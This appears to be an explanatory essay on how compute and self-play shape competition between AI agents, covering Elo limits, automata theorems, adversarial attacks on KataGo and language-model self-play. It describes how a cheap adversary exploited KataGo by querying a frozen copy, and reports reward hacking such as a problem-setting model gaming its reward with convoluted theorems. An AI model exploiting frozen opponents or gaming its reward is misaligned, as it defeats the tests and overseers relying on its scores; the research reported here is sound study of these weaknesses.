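The ceiling of perfect play also limits the advantage of faster growth. If A's compute grows fourfold a year and B's threefold, and both start with a thousandth of the compute that perfect play requires, A reaches perfect play after five years, when it is winning 86% of the games. B reaches it after about six years and four months, and the two are level from then on. On a larger board this happens later, because each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed by seven.

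Chess is too big for anyone to compute perfect play from the opening position, but correspondence chess seems to have come close to it in practice. Players have days for each move and may use any engine they like. Ten people shared the title in the 33rd world championship final, which ran from 2022 to 2025. Of its 136 games, 126 were draws, and the ten wins all resulted from one player's death (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

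The share of draws was only slightly lower in the previous final. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted one ordinary decisive game in 120, excluding the games of a player who seems to have forfeited and a win that came from a clerical error. The champion, Jon Edwards, benefited from both. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls winning a tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. He attributes the change since then to affordable desktop computers, huge databases of games and neural-network engines, which most of his opponents now have too.

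The engines are still improving. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 gains up to 44 Elo on version 18 in their tests and wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses. So the engines still make mistakes, and the long run of draws means only that these are rarely big enough to lose from a balanced position. The Spectator explains that the organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship avoid a string of draws by starting games from risky, unbalanced openings. How much an extra unit of compute helps an engine therefore depends partly on the starting positions the organisers choose.

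### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

The formula also assumes that a single number can describe how good a player is, which isn't true in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose three players choose at random, but each has a different favourite move, played two thirds of the time, and plays the other two moves one sixth of the time each. The paper-lover scores 62.5% against the rock-lover, as does the scissors-lover against the paper-lover and the rock-lover against the scissors-lover. All three have the same overall record and therefore the same Elo rating, which wrongly predicts a 50% score for every pairing.

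*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) uses players of this kind to measure how far a game departs from a simple ranking. If the players may choose only rock or scissors, playing rock more often is always at least as good, so a ranking makes sense. Once paper is allowed, players can beat one another in a circle, and this pattern becomes stronger the more often each player chooses its favourite move.

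Most real games lie in between, with a ladder of skill and some circles, according to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023). Elo works when the ladder is the larger part. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proposes giving each player two scores instead of one, which can represent circles but is harder to read as a ranking. Its subtitle also describes real games as "transitive, not additive", meaning that even when the stronger player is always the favourite, the odds need not multiply as Elo requires. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, Elo makes A a 4-to-1 favourite over C, but the real odds may be different. The prediction that A will score 98% against a player at B's old level relies on this multiplication, so it is less secure than the prediction of 70% against B, which is closer to what Jones measured.

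When strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, A can double its compute and still lose to B because A settled on rock and B on paper. Programs can go round such circles during training, as each adapts to the other's latest strategy.

### Which gaps close and which persist

Once the faster player is close to perfect play, the slower player catches up even though its rival's lead in compute keeps growing. Something similar may happen with AI models in general. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued that developers with small budgets will approach the performance of the largest ones, because each further increase in compute improves performance by less. They mainly measured performance by a language model's error in predicting the next token. Fogelson and colleagues, including the same three researchers, then examined which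 other measures the argument works for.

They imagine two developers who start with compute *C*₀. One's compute grows *b*-fold a year and the other's *a*-fold, with *b* > *a* > 1. Let *P*(*C*) be the performance that a developer gets from compute *C*, on a smooth curve that never goes down. After *t* years the gap between them is

*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀).

If *P* has an upper limit, the gap eventually shrinks towards zero. Both developers' compute grows without end, so *P* rises towards the same limit for both, though sooner for the faster developer. That limit is the lowest value that *P* never exceeds.

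If *P* has no upper limit, whether the gap closes depends on how fast *P* grows with *C*. If *P* = log *C*, the gap is *t*(log *b* − log *a*), which widens every year. If *P* = log log *C*, the gap settles at a constant, log(log *b* / log *a*). Fogelson and colleagues proved that, as long as the growth of an unbounded *P* is reasonably regular, the gap closes only if *P* grows more slowly than log log *C*. Even log log *C* grows very slowly, rising by only about 0.7 when *C* goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations. The same threshold applies if the two developers' compute grows as different powers of time instead of exponentially.

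Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap closes and "mighty" if it doesn't. A win rate against a fixed opponent is meek because it cannot exceed 100%, as the columns for A and B against the old player show. Elo that rises with the logarithm of compute is mighty, and so is Bradley–Terry strength. In a finite game such as Hex, though, strength stops rising at perfect play, so it is bounded. They therefore say that strength in games "may be unbounded", depending on the game.

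Whether a cheap agent can nearly catch up with an expensive one may depend on how the same ability is measured. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Success can't go above 100%, so in time a cheap agent will suit this engineer almost as well as the most expensive one. The second wants the longest task that an agent can finish with a tolerable chance of error. Tasks can always be longer, and the better-funded agent stays ahead. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the gap takes to close. On a bounded measure, the gap usually widens before it shrinks, and it may stay wide for years.

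Premise 4 concerns what rivals get from competing with each other, not either kind of measure. Fogelson and colleagues treat such positional payoffs separately, because they depend on rank rather than on the level reached. Their function *P* takes one developer's compute, but rank depends on every developer's. Rank also doesn't follow a smooth curve, because it can jump when a tiny increase in compute moves one developer past another. If a government gives a contract each year to whichever model scores highest on some test, the faster-growing developer can win it every year, even as both models approach a perfect score. When luck affects the result, the expected reward behaves more like the win rate between the two.

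In the random-number game, suppose the numbers lie between 0 and 1 and A draws twice as many as B. When A draws two and B draws one, A's best number averages 0.67 and B's averages 0.50. When A draws 2,000 and B draws 1,000, the averages are 0.9995 and 0.9990. Payoffs based on the size of the best number would then be almost the same for both players, but A would still have the higher number in two games out of three.

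## How much larger a player must be to exploit a smaller one

Under the power law in compute, a player with twice its rival's compute keeps the same edge however large both become. Game theorists have also studied contests where the game itself is trivial and each player's only problem is to predict the other without becoming predictable. In those contests, the advantage of being larger by any fixed ratio shrinks to nothing as both players grow.

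### Players with a fixed number of states

In each round of odds and evens, A and B show 0 or 1 at the same moment. B wins if the numbers match and A wins if they differ. A player that tosses a fair coin every round wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, even one that knows about the coin, so the value of the game is an even split. In any zero-sum game, minimax play guarantees the weaker player at least the value of the game on average, provided it knows the right odds and draws its moves at random.

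Suppose the player has no coin to flip and is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines which number the machine shows and, given what the opponent showed, which state it enters next. The current state is its only memory, so an automaton with *n* states remembers log₂*n* bits.

Suppose A has two states, one showing 0 and the other showing 1. It starts at 0, stays put after a win and switches after a loss. Because B knows A's design, it can win every round with two states of its own by showing 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. An automaton can't make random choices while it plays, but A's owner can pick an automaton at random before the first round and keep the choice secret. How many states does B then need?

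### An exponential gap

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that a larger player needs exponentially more states than a smaller one to keep an advantage in the long run. Let player A have *n* states and player B have *Q*(*n*), which is at least *n*. If ln *Q*(*n*) / *n* tends to zero as *n* grows, the average payoff over infinitely many rounds tends to the value of the game played once. Every polynomial meets this condition, even *n*¹⁰⁰.

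The proof, in a working paper of the same title by Ben-Porath (1991), gives A a simple defence. A's owner tosses a coin *n* times and stores the results as a list in A's *n* states. A then plays the list over and over, ignoring B. If the list has 1,000 tosses and B starts a pass through it in a given state, B's chance of predicting at least 600 of them is about 1 in 7 billion, the same as the chance of getting at least 600 heads. If B has a million states, the chance that even one of them would do so well as a starting state is at most about 1 in 7,000. Each state's chance shrinks exponentially as the list gets longer, so B needs exponentially many states to have a good chance that one of them succeeds.

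Ben-Porath also showed that if B has somewhat more than exponentially many states, on the order of e^(*cn* ln *n*) for some constant *c*, it does as well as if it saw each of A's moves in advance.

*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) gives the threshold for such near-perfect prediction. If each player has *r* possible moves, about *r*^*n* states are enough for any payoffs, and for some payoffs B needs that many. In odds and evens the threshold is 2^*n*, but B's win rate does not jump there, since with 1.999^*n* states B already wins almost every round.

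An information bound in their proof also limits what a smaller B can do. When A begins another pass through its list, B's *m* states can hold at most log₂*m* bits of information about *n* random bits. If B wins a share *p* of the rounds, then

1 − *H*(*p*) ≤ log₂(*m*) / *n*,

where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂*p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The left side is 0 when B wins half the rounds and 1 when it wins them all. With *m* = 2^(*n*/2), for example, B can win at most 89%. Neyman and Spencer left open exactly how well B can do below the threshold.

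### Guess and check

In *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, Makarov (2020) studied a stricter task for B, in which one fixed automaton must win all but a finite number of rounds against every *n*-state opponent. Makarov proved that this takes at least about 2^*n* states, and that 2^*n* times a polynomial is enough.

Ben-Porath's method is to guess and check. B has a list of every automaton that A could be. It assumes that A is the first one and plays the perfect reply. If B loses a round, the guess was wrong, and B moves on to the next automaton, starting from the state it would have reached by now. Eventually B guesses right and never loses again.

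A could be using any of *n*^(2*n*+1) × 2^*n* automata, because there are *n* possible starting states, *n* choices for each of the 2*n* transitions, and two choices of number for each state. For *n* = 10, that is about 10²⁴ automata, and B needs up to ten states to play against each one.

Makarov's improvement works because little of A's design matters once B is winning. From then on, A follows only the transitions that come after a loss, so its moves run through an opening sequence and then repeat in a loop. Machines with *n* states can produce at most *n* × 2^(*n*+1) such patterns, or 20,480 for *n* = 10, and B can guess the pattern instead of the whole machine.

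With this shortcut, B can no longer track A's state after a wrong guess. Makarov therefore has B try the patterns in a random order, with many copies of each, and proves that at least one such order beats every *n*-state opponent. The proof does not identify that order.

B needs at least about 2^*n* states, because A might be a single loop of *n* moves. There are about 2^*n*/*n* such loops, and B needs a separate loop of at least *n* states to match each one.

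### What growth does to a lead

If B has three times as many bits of memory as A, it has *n*³ states to A's *n*, which is only a polynomial lead. The information bound gives the most B can win if A plays a random list.

| A's states | B's states | B's share of wins, at most | States B needs to win almost always, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 million | 76% | 10³⁰ |
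| 1,000 | 1 billion | 60% | 10³⁰¹ |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 54% | 10³⁰¹⁰ |

Triple the memory might be enough for B to win nearly every round at ten states, but at 10,000 states it adds at most four wins per hundred rounds.

Even an exponential lead disappears if both players grow by the same factor. If A has 20 states and B has about a million (2²⁰), B is at the threshold. If both become ten times as large, A has 200 states and B about ten million, and B can win at most 70%. After another tenfold increase in both, the limit is 57%. To stay at the threshold when A grows tenfold, B would have to raise its number of states to the tenth power.

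This contradicts premise 4 in the same direction as Braun's chess results, in which equal growth in search helped the weaker side. It is compatible with the bigger player's steady advantage in Hex, because Jones's players were still learning the game and bigger players had learned more. In odds and evens, players have nothing left to learn about the single game, much as in Hex once both players are perfect.

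For the trading agents, the theorems apply to the guessing part of the contest. If A randomizes the timing and size of its orders, B will gain little by trying to predict them. But B can still search more of the exchange and find more bargains.

### What the theorems leave out

Ben-Porath's theorem keeps the game played in each round fixed while the players grow without limit. A whole game of Go can be treated as one round in which each "move" is a complete plan for playing, but there are so many plans that no real computer is large by comparison. The minimax guarantee doesn't protect a program that can't work out perfect play in Go.

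The theorems also measure a player's size by its memory and leave out time. Ben-Porath distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of choosing it, and analyses only the first. Payoffs are averages over endless play, so a losing streak of any finite length does not affect them. At a million rounds a second, B would need more than 35 years to go through 2⁵⁰ wrong guesses. Neyman and Spencer say they have not determined how long the larger player takes to outguess the smaller one.

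Unlike the automata, a real program with a good source of random numbers can make a new random choice every round, and then no amount of memory helps its rival in odds and evens.

Real players also pay for memory instead of receiving a fixed allowance. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2018) charge each player a small amount for every state. Their main result concerns games in which limited players can cooperate, but they also point out that zero-sum games may have more than one equilibrium payoff. In that case, the outcome would depend heavily on the players' relative computing power, so something like premise 4 could still hold between firms that buy their capacity.

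### Cheap attacks on superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a smaller player that exploited KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. This is surprising if a larger player needs an exponential lead to exploit a smaller one, because a smaller player should then be unlikely to exploit a larger one.

A second program, the adversary, trained only on games against frozen copies of KataGo. It could not see KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position and use the outputs to predict KataGo's replies. Training started against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved, because a beginner would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn slowly.

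Training Wang and colleagues' first adversary took 20 days of computing on one V100, an older Nvidia chip, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

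So the researchers trained another adversary against the patched program, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

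The adversary examined only 600 positions per move. KataGo's developers estimate that each doubling of speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo. By that estimate, a player otherwise equal to KataGo would win between 2% and 8% of games if it examined 600 positions per move and KataGo examined 4,096.

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet even amateurs easily beat the adversary, which makes this another rock-paper-scissors cycle. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help, even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start.

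Ordinary strong play achieves much less. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game badly and won the next two.

### Repairs that held until the next attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a network released the following May. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary against that network for about half as long again as its original training, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

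Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They attacked later versions of KataGo that had been given more of the same practice. They trained another copy over nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and it learned to beat the adversary. They also built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual design works outwards from small patches, which may have been why it missed the rings.

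| Repair | Positions the defender examines per move | Games the new adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three repairs worked well against the original adversary but failed against adversaries trained to beat them. The adversary that won 42% had used 26% of the defender's total training compute. Another, trained with less than 5%, beat the same defender in 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. The repairs increased the compute needed for an attack, but they left other weaknesses. One adversary that didn't use rings won 91% of games against the December 2023 KataGo, at 512 positions per move, by getting it to give away two stones at a crucial moment.

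More search made the network harder to beat but did not stop the attacks. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* reports that a ring attack won 65% of games against the same December 2023 network when the network searched 4,096 positions per move. The attack won 27% when the network searched 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's summary of the work.

Progress over the nine rounds resembled the escalation seen in the bacteria experiments. Defenders generally beat earlier adversaries, and adversaries beat earlier defenders. But to a human, the successive attacks were minor variations on the ring and no harder to stop. The defender had learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule that a beginner picks up quickly.

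*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two network designs and cut the old adversary's chance of success from 70% to 24%, as estimated from 24 of its games. Earlier repairs had also done well against the old adversary, so this is weak evidence that the mixed design would withstand a new one. KataGo's training run switched to transformers in August 2026, and its developers describe them as stronger and more efficient. The same month, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quoted the former world number one Ke Jie as saying that people can still beat the best programs with chaotic, apparently senseless moves, even after giving them nine stones. He said this on a livestream and did not test the new networks.

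### Frozen and moving opponents

Attacks like these are consistent with the theorems. A lemma in Ben-Porath's proof shows that if B knows A's automaton, *n* states are enough for B to do as well as if it saw every move in advance. Makarov shows that *n*² states are enough if B knows everything about the automaton except its starting state. B needs exponentially many states only because it doesn't know which automaton it faces. A random list protects A while the list stays secret, but Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network as often as they liked.

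Knowing how KataGo played would not have helped its attackers if it had played perfectly, just as knowing that an opponent chooses by tossing a coin doesn't help you beat them. KataGo could be exploited because it played far from perfectly in some positions, even though it beat every human in ordinary games. It had rarely reached those positions in self-play training, because its opponent was a copy with the same habits.

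Some known automata can be beaten only by a player of equal size, but a flaw can let a much smaller player win. For example, a thousand-state automaton might show 0 in the first round and, if it loses that round, show 0 forever. B can beat it with a single state that always shows 0, however well the automaton's other states are designed. In such cases, neither an opponent's number of states nor the compute used to train it is a good guide to how large a player must be to beat it.

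Finding the flaw takes the most compute, and the theorems don't account for that compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and suggest that a defender might do better by continuing to update while attackers try to learn its weaknesses.

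If the owner of trading agent A leaves it unchanged for a year, and the owner of rival agent B can run a copy of it, B may find a profitable weakness with a fraction of A's compute. If A's owner retrains it every week, B's owner has to keep paying for new attacks. A general cut in compute prices makes both the attacks and the repairs cheaper, so it doesn't by itself make A safer.

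## Whether agents trained against each other improve in absolute terms

Agents that learn mainly from each other don't necessarily become more capable in absolute terms. The Red Queen argument depends on the assumption that they do, while their relative positions stay the same. Training rewards whatever beats the current opponent, which may be a general skill or a trick that works on no other opponent. KataGo learned Go by playing itself and became stronger than any human, yet it loses to a program that amateurs can beat.

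### What a 50% win rate leaves open

An agent that plays a copy of itself wins half its games on average, whatever its skill. The win rate stays at 50% if both copies improve equally fast, if they learn nothing, or if they move together from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. For this reason, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) warn in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* that researchers can't tell from reward whether competing agents are improving evenly or have stagnated.

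A score that does change can also be misleading. In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) trained four defenders to hold off an attacker that designs enemy units. After 500 games, defenders that had faced a learning attacker survived for 83 steps on average, while those that had faced an attacker acting at random survived for 216 because their attacker was worse. Yet the defenders that had faced the learning attacker spread out to cover separate threats in 93% of games, compared with only 13% for the others.

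Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a remedy in 1995, when they were evolving neural networks to chase and evade each other. After a run, they played the best individual from each generation against the best opponent from that generation and every earlier one. Biologists do much the same with stored bacteria and water fleas revived from mud, but a computer can keep an exact copy of every ancestor.

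Suppose one lineage of players gains 100 Elo points per generation, another cycles from rock to paper to scissors, and a third never changes. Their current members would score as follows.

| Lineage | Against a copy of itself | Against its parent | Against its grandparent | Against its great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 50% | 64% | 76% | 85% |
| Cycling | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
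| Unchanged | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Cliff and Miller drew the results as a grid of grey squares. They expected steady progress to appear as smooth shading and regular cycling as diagonal bands. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 such grids in the literature, none with regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten were an irregular patchwork that Cartlidge and Bullock call tartan.

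Some researchers had taken the tartan pattern as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock tested this by evolving players of rock-paper-scissors, a game whose cycles are known in advance. In their simplest version, the players completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the grid showed bands. But cycles of irregular length produced tartan, and random drift could too. Cartlidge and Bullock recommend supplementing the grid with measures specific to the game, such as how often each side plays rock.

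Even a perfect record against its ancestors is limited evidence that an agent has improved in absolute terms, because the ancestors all belong to one family. KataGo's newer networks beat its older ones, but those wins did not reveal the weakness that the ring attack exploits. Measuring absolute capability requires a standard from outside the family, such as opponents the agent never trained against or a task with fixed scoring. Jones had such a standard in Hex, where a perfect player served as the zero point of the scale.

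### Sorting networks and hide-and-seek

The classic success measured against an outside standard involves sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Human designers had shortened the list for 16 numbers from 65 steps in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to match them by evolving 65,536 networks at a time and scoring each on how many sample inputs it sorted correctly. The best working network had 65 steps.

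Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 inputs, and it scored a point for every input its paired network failed to sort. The best network now needed 61 steps, one more than the human record.

Hillis gives two reasons for the improvement. When many networks shared a flaw, the tests that exposed it spread, which kept the population from settling on a mediocre design. Fewer tests were also wasted on inputs that nearly every network could already sort, so each generation took less computation and longer runs became practical. Part of the gain may therefore come from the longer runs. Hillis also gave the networks a head start by filling in the first 32 steps from the best known human designs. But the improvement is not in doubt, because anyone can count a network's steps and check that it sorts. The parasites' tests were also all valid, since a sorting network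 should be able to sort any list of numbers.

Baker and colleagues had no such count for hide-and-seek. They put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if not, and the seekers got the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching objects.

After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, using an oddity of the simulation that surprised the researchers. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

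Baker and colleagues tested how much of this apparent escalation was general skill by retraining the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with some that started from scratch and others that had been trained to explore unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher on three of the five tasks. On a task that required counting hidden boxes, they did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore. They learned to build a shelter, which hiders had practised for millions of games, more slowly than the agents that started from scratch, and ended up performing equally well.

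Baker and colleagues suspect the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse separately. They also think the game has only these six phases, so the escalation would have ended there no matter how long training continued.

### Where the circles are

Whether two rivals cycle through strategies without improving depends partly on how good they already are. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most games people play for enjoyment have the same shape when their strategies are stacked by strength. The width of each level is the number of strategies there that beat one another in a cycle. The stack is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and wide in the middle, where many different styles are about equally good. It narrows again near perfect play.

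The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues consider games in which both players can use their opening moves to signal a number while each can still win or lose. They design strategies that signal their own number, read the opponent's, look up which of the two is supposed to win, and play accordingly. Any pattern of wins and losses is then possible, including a cycle through all the strategies. If there is room to signal *n* bits, the cycle can contain 2^*n* strategies. Tic-tac-toe has room for 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies, and Go has room for at least 1,000 bits. These strategies are unrealistic because they often lose on purpose, but the proof shows how much room a game can leave for players to change strategies without improving.

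To see whether this also holds for more natural strategies, Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine real games. For most of them, they played about a thousand search programs of varying depth against each other, including some designed to lose. They then looked for the mixture of programs that no other program could beat on average, set its members aside as the top level, and repeated the process with the rest. In all nine games, the levels of middling strength were the largest. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern among people, in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

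Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated learning. They started with a small group of the weakest programs and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest program that could beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through the same strategies. Large enough groups reached the strongest program in almost every experiment, because a newcomer had to beat many styles at once. A single opponent is always enough only when strength is a simple ranking, with no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

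In some games, players have to mix more strategies as play improves. One example is Blotto, in which two players divide their soldiers among several battlefields without seeing each other's choice, and any fixed division loses to some other. Guessing a rival's next order in trading may be more like Blotto than chess. If so, two trading agents could become very strong and still spend most of their effort cycling through counters to each other's strategies.

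If extra compute moves both players up a game shaped like a spinning top, their contest should become less circular. This is only a tendency, because players of very different strength can also form a cycle. KataGo beats human amateurs, who beat an adversary that beats KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that real games don't divide into clean levels, and claim only that each level as a whole does at least as well as those below it.

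### Programs that fight over memory

Clark's prediction that competing AI agents would improve one another came from an experiment in *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more short programs, called warriors, share a memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior can overwrite any cell, so it can crash another by placing an invalid instruction where the other is about to execute. The usual tactics are bombing memory at random, self-copying, and scanning for the enemy before striking.

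A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. The search kept the best warrior of each behavioural type for the model to modify further. Types were defined by how much memory a warrior used and how many parallel processes it started. A warrior scored higher the longer it survived and the fewer others survived with it.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved specialists against fixed targets, one for each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the specialists beat or tied 96% of the human warriors. But the average specialist beat or tied only 28% of them, so individually they generalized poorly.

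Kumar and colleagues then ran the search against a growing set of opponents. Each of 96 runs started from a different human-written warrior. In the first round, the search evolved a warrior to beat it. In each later round, it evolved a warrior to beat the starting warrior and all the previous winners, which stayed unchanged. To measure absolute progress, the researchers played each round's winner one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors and counted how many it beat or tied.

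That count rose over the rounds, although the search never used the human collection as its target. One of the better warriors, which Kumar and colleagues chose as an example, beat 80% of the collection outright. This is the clearest evidence here that a Red Queen process can produce general skill, because the human warriors never changed.

Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, though their code did not become more similar. Kumar and colleagues measured each warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the human opponents, and these lists drew closer together across runs. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a summary for general readers, compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately. The effect is weak. It shows up only in the statistics of many runs, and at the observed pace full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Within a single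 run, behaviour also changed less and less, but this is partly a result of the setup, in which each new winner makes up a smaller share of a growing list of opponents.

In some runs, a new warrior had to beat only the previous winner, and in others it had to beat up to the last ten. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles of three, in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Using ten past rounds instead of one reduced the number of these cycles by 77%. Yet performance against the human collection improved in every version, however many past winners a warrior had to beat. Cycles in a record therefore don't prove that the players have stopped improving.

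None of this tests cheaper compute, because the same small model did the writing in every round and the search procedure didn't change. In preliminary trials, larger models brought no significant improvement. The gains came from facing more opponents, and it is unknown whether more computation per round would speed them up. Past winners were also kept fixed, so only one side could adapt.

### Language models that play games

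Self-play made Go programs better at Go. Developers hope that self-play on a game, even a made-up card game with no practical use, will improve a language model's mathematics and general reasoning. Self-play on language models is therefore a direct test of whether skill carries over from the game to other tasks.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison. Earlier projects had trained models on a handful of games written by hand, and had named the shortage of games as their main limit. Li and colleagues had language models write 26 new two-player games, each ending in a win for one player or a draw. A second model independently programmed every game from the same rules, and the researchers discarded any game whose two versions ever gave different results. Three older games brought the total to 29 families.

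Li and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. They first trained it to imitate Qwen3-32B, a model eight times its size, as the larger model played games against itself. The small model then played the games against a copy of itself and learned from the results. They tested it on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning, none of which involves an opponent.

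| Training | Average score on the 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 45.5 |
| Imitating the larger model on ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8 |
| Imitating its self-play on three games | 60.6 |
| Imitating its self-play on all 29 families | 62.5 |
| The same, then self-play of its own | 64.9 |

Of the total gain of 19.4 points, 15.3 were available from the larger model without any games. Using games instead of ordinary problems added 1.7 points, and the model's own self-play added 2.4. So skill from rivalry carried over modestly to tasks without a rival, though some of the last 2.4 points may have come from the extra training itself.

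Variety mattered here too. Training on three games was no better than training on ordinary problems, but the benefit outside the games grew with the number of game families. A model trained on one game can do well by learning that game's quirks, which help little in other games.

### Problem-setters and solvers

Many recent systems train on problems instead of games. One copy of a language model invents the problems, another tries to solve them, and both learn from the outcome. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero do this without any tasks written by people. This resembles Hillis's parasites, except that the copy inventing problems usually gets the most reward for those at the edge of the solver's ability, and little or nothing for impossible ones.

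In practice this tends to stall, though in principle it could continue indefinitely. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds, drifting back towards the model it started from. The problems look varied but keep requiring the same few patterns of reasoning. With a method that penalises this repetition, the model kept improving for all five rounds of the test.

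*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the decline in formal mathematics, where a program called Lean checks every proof. When its reward depended only on how hard the solver found its problems, the setter learned to write long, convoluted theorems. Eventually more than 80% of them had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". These theorems earned the reward but taught the solver little about the ones it was meant to prove. Freezing the setter did not work either, because the solver soon learned all it could from a fixed supply of problems.

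To address this, Bailey and colleagues had a third copy of the model grade each invented problem on its clarity and its relevance to a theorem that the solver had not yet proved. With this addition, a model with 7 billion parameters proved more of a set of 3,323 theorems than a related model with 671 billion. However, the smaller model had eight attempts at each theorem in each of 200 rounds, while the larger one had only four attempts at each in total. In a fairer comparison, with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model, they estimate that their method would eventually solve 7% more theorems. Both comparisons count theorems from the training set, so they show real progress against a fixed standard but not that the skill transfers to other mathematics.

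*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests why setters go wrong when Hillis's parasites did not. The rules of a game limit what a player can do and determine who has won, but nothing comparable checks a question written in ordinary language. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested such a check by strictly filtering the invented tasks before training. Training then stayed stable under every reward they tried, even one that only measured whether the solver's answers agreed with one another, whereas no reward kept it stable without the filter.

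It is also unclear what counts as improvement. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning mainly made models more likely to use lines of reasoning they could already produce. In other work it cites, models got more answers right at the first attempt, but their answers became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem, so a developer who tracked only first-attempt scores would have seen steady progress.

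### When the skill is general

The trading agents may or may not improve in absolute terms. Suppose A trains only against B, and B always splits a large order into ten equal parts. A's easiest gains come from spotting the first part and buying ahead of the rest. This tactic is profitable only until B's owner changes the habit, and it is useless against anyone else. A would then resemble a Core War specialist, or the KataGo defender that learned to recognise particular rings.

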